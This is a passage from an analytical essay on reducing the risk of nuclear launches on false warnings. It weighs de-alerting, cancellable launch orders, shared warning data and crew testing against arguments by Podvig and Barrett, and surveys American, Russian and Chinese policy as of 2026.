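Past mistakes suggest that somebody should be assigned to question the warning. An officer on the *Vincennes* mentioned a commercial flight, but nobody pursued it, and investigators of the *Gettysburg* shootdown found that people had failed to voice concerns. Under the American manual, staff at the Missile Warning Center must give regional commanders a "worst case" scenario and also identify information they know to be false. It's hard for one person to do both well in two minutes.

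The role could easily become a formality. If the doubting officer speaks on every call and is right every time, others may stop listening, and they can discount an objection from someone whose job is to object. The officer would need a separate line to the sensors and enough rank to hold the warning at low confidence during a check. No published test shows how much such an officer would improve judgments about missile warnings.

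### Measuring how often crews say no

Unannounced exercises could show how well a crew rejects false alarms when it believes they may be real. Like the training, they would have to include simulated attacks as well as false alarms.

Measuring how reliably a crew stops false alarms would take a long time. If a crew stopped 59 test alarms in a row, its commanders could be 95 percent confident that it stops at least 95 percent of such alarms. Showing with the same confidence that it stops at least 99 percent would take 299 in a row. With one test a week, the first result would take more than a year and the second almost six years. Commanders could get an answer sooner by pooling the results of several crews, but they might then miss one weak crew among many good ones.

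The exercises themselves are dangerous. Simulated data caused the alarm of November 1979, and to prevent confusion, the current manual requires crews to begin exercise reports by saying "exercise" three times. A surprise test has to omit that warning, so it should run on consoles with no outgoing connection to the live network, under a supervisor who can end it at once. This makes the test less realistic, because it can't include the people at the other end of the line, but the added safety is worth it.

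### Forces that can wait

None of these measures gives a government more time before impact. It gains time to decide only if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate, which usually depends on submarines at sea and on communications that could still reach them.

Some American silo missiles might survive too. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles remained after a Russian first strike. If that is right, the United States would lose less by waiting than the phrase "use them or lose them" implies.

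The United States could go further and retire its silo missiles, the weapons that most need a quick decision. But an enemy would then have fewer targets to destroy, and the country would have little besides its submarines to rely on if someone found a reliable way to track them.

Russia is less free to rely on submarines. Podvig wrote that its military had long debated shifting the balance of its nuclear forces from land to submarines but showed no sign of doing so. American submarines can also fire from close to Russia, and their missiles can arrive in 15 minutes or less. Barrett therefore suggests that the United States consider keeping its submarines where Russian satellites could detect a launch, or fitting their missiles with less accurate warheads, which would threaten Russian silos less. Both ideas conflict with an American requirement, set out in 2013, to be able to attack an enemy's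 nuclear forces. The new guidance that the Arms Control Association described in August 2026 may relax that requirement, which would make such steps easier to justify.

### Taking missiles off alert

*De-alerting* means making weapons physically unable to launch for hours, days or longer, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles. If nobody can fire within the decision window, people have time to discover that an alarm is false. A promise not to launch on warning gives weaker protection, as does the 1994 agreement under which the United States and Russia removed targets from their missiles' computers. Podvig notes that leaders could reverse either in minutes if they believed a warning.

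Most de-alerting proposals would take only some missiles off alert and let the other side verify it. Barrett lists this approach among the steps Washington should consider, because it might make Russian leaders less afraid of a surprise attack.

Podvig doubts that a partial measure would achieve this. He compared the forces of 2005 with hypothetical forces of 500 alert warheads on each side, and found that fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike if the forces were smaller, so Russia would have as much reason as before to launch on warning. His calculation assumes that Russia would reduce its forces in its usual way. The result could be different if Russia put fewer warheads on each silo missile or kept more submarines on patrol, but he thought the Russian military would reject both changes.

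His more important objection is to verification. If each side can see the other's missiles, each will be able to see the other putting its missiles back on alert in a crisis. Whichever side finished first could attack while the other's missiles were still disabled, so both would have a reason to start early. This "re-alerting race" could be more dangerous than keeping the missiles on alert.

Verification also does nothing to prevent an accident, because a missile that can't launch is harmless in a false alarm whether or not a foreign inspector has seen it. Podvig therefore proposes that countries keep their whole force off alert most of the time without revealing when. An attacker could never be sure of finding the missiles disabled, and no treaty would be needed. He points out that bombers are already off alert and that submarines on patrol are in a similar position, so the change would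 mostly affect land-based missiles.

Secretly taking missiles off alert does more to solve the problem of the race than the problem of trust. A country that does this protects others from its own mistakes but gives them no reason to do the same. It would presumably restore the alert in a crisis, when a false alarm is most believable. The benefit in calm times could still be large. In the 2013 fault-tree model, ruling out launches in calm times cut the median risk by two-thirds, and missiles that can't be fired would have the same effect. The engineering is less certain, since Podvig leaves the methods to people with access to secret designs.

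### Orders that a president can cancel

Falcone and colleagues would keep the missiles ready but change the order the president gives. Their proposal, "decide under attack", comes from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the forces to carry out a delayed strike. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If the president died or lost contact, the forces could still carry it out.

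The proposal is meant to ease the fear that nobody will be left to decide later, which drives hasty decisions. It would also give warning crews time to correct a report after sending it. It wouldn't save missiles destroyed in their silos during the delay, so it depends on enough weapons surviving.

The paper acknowledges one weakness, which is that an enemy or a terrorist group might send a convincing false signal through several systems, wait for the delayed order, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. In response, the paper argues that the delay gives people time to notice, and that other channels would still work because no real warheads had landed.

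If a delayed launch order took effect unless cancelled, a broken connection could cause a launch by blocking the cancellation. At present, a broken connection prevents a launch, because crews can't fire without an order. Presidents might also give a delayed order more readily because it seemed safe. Suppose a president would fire irrevocably on one in 100 false alarms, but would issue a cancellable order on one in five. If one cancellation in 100 failed, the risk of a mistaken strike would be a fifth of the risk with irrevocable orders. If one in ten failed, the risk would be double.

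Requiring positive confirmation would be safer than relying on a cancellation. The forces would hold the order but could carry it out only after sensors reported nuclear explosions on American territory. The United States already has satellites that detect such explosions, but they can also be wrong. Barrett gives the example of an asteroid that exploded over the Pacific in October 1990. American satellites recorded it as a possible nuclear event, and the Pentagon took months to establish what it was. About eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton, the yield of a very small nuclear weapon. The order would therefore have to require several explosions near expected targets, and a person to judge them.

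### Launch notices and shared data

Advance notice of a test is the easiest way to explain a real missile that isn't part of an attack. But the notice has to reach the people monitoring the warning screens, and Norway's notice in 1995 didn't. An attacker could also announce a false test as cover, and once notices are routine, a launch that someone forgot to announce looks more suspicious.

Sharing live warning data would go further. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers could have compared what their systems detected. The two governments had still not carried out the agreement when Podvig wrote in 2006. About ten years later, Barrett suggested reopening talks on a joint centre, or letting Russia put launch sensors on or near American silos. If a Russian satellite then mistook a fire for a launch, the sensors at the Montana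 silos would show that no missile had left.

Podvig thinks the same sensors could cause an accident. In a crisis, Russian officers might suspect tampering if the sensors reported nothing. Shared data could create a similar misunderstanding if one side detected an attack and the other reported nothing, which is the situation the exchange is meant to resolve. Every new connection also adds unforeseen ways for the two systems to interact.

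This is a serious objection to putting shared data directly into the warning computers, but a weaker one to a separate office where officers talk to each other. Taken literally, the complexity argument would also count against the two-sensor rule, which added a connection and has clearly been useful. A shared centre should probably begin with test notices and explanations of past alarms, so that both sides know how it works before they need it in a crisis.

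### Could better warning make Russia more dangerous?

Podvig also opposed helping Russia repair its warning system, which had lost radars and satellites after the Soviet Union broke up. His argument starts with geography, which gives Russia less warning time than the United States. He estimated that the United States would usually have confirmation from satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact, while Russia might not detect an attack until about 20 minutes before and might not confirm it until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10.

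Podvig believes that Soviet planners expected an attack only during a crisis, when they would have time to disperse their forces and move leaders to bunkers. In peacetime, Russia could not rely on launching on warning, and its officers had a strong bias against doing so. The early-warning system's decline made them trust it even less, which Podvig considers "probably" a good thing. A sudden repair could raise their confidence more than the improvement in the equipment justified.

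He applies the same argument to the United States, whose warning system is better and more trusted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good system raises one serious false alarm every ten years and leaders act on one in five. They would launch by mistake every 50 years on average. With a poor system that raises a false alarm every year, they would do so only every 100 years if they acted on one in 100.

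Barrett reaches the opposite conclusion about Russia. He wrote after November 2015, when Russia had one working early-warning satellite. A country that fears a first strike may keep its plan to launch on warning even when it knows its sensors are poor, and will then be more likely to launch on a false warning. Satellites that view the same area from several angles would produce fewer false alarms, and good coverage could reassure leaders in a crisis that no attack had begun. Podvig thought this reassurance was worth little, and that leaders who believed they could manage a crisis would be more willing to start one.

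Much depends on whether distrust of the warning system lasts under pressure. Podvig's case is persuasive for calm periods, but he accepts that Russia would probably use the system in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous and a frightened leader may stop discounting the system's warnings. He also offers no direct evidence of how far Russian officers trusted their equipment. Deliberately leaving a nuclear-armed state with poor sensors therefore seems unwise. His argument better supports improving the sensors gradually, giving crews time to learn the new system's faults, and not shortening the procedure because the equipment is better. The same advice applies to China's new system and to the American replacement satellites.

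Podvig would prefer to take warning systems out of the launch decision altogether. That would remove the danger for any country whose forces could survive an attack without them.

### What governments have done

The United States has moved furthest from retiring its silo missiles. Every year since the 2017 budget, Congress had forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400. A law President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 makes that minimum permanent, and the missiles must be "operationally available", according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. The Air Force must also keep all 450 launch facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, so only a new act of Congress can now reduce the force. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would also have barred spending to lower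 the missiles' alert level, as earlier laws did.

Agreements with Russia have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits informally. The treaty had also required notice of missile launches. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko called for continuing the notices. A separate 1988 agreement also requires them, so some obligation remains.

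Hours after the treaty expired, the Pentagon said the two countries would resume high-level military talks suspended in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026). A working channel between commanders could help explain an alarm if someone answers within minutes.

| Measure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two-action release | In the American manual of 2011 for regional warnings in peacetime |
| Retiring silo missiles | Rejected in American law |
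| De-alerting | Bombers are off alert, but the United States keeps its silo missiles ready |
| Secret de-alerting | Unknown, since the proposal depends on secrecy |
| Cancellable or conditional orders | A proposal that no government has publicly adopted |
| Launch notices | A US–Russian practice that lost one of its legal bases, with no Chinese equivalent |
| Joint warning centre | Agreed in 1998 but not put into practice |

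On November 19, 2026, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps for managing those risks. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals, which may leave room for smaller measures. China and the United States had last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023.

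Such a dialogue could include Hayes's suggestion that nuclear-armed states show each other their procedures for avoiding and correcting false warnings. This would require no weapons cuts or links between computers. Governments might fear that an enemy would learn how to imitate or hide an attack. But the United States has already released much of its manual to a private institute, with the sensitive passages blacked out, so it could give Russian and Chinese officers at least that much.
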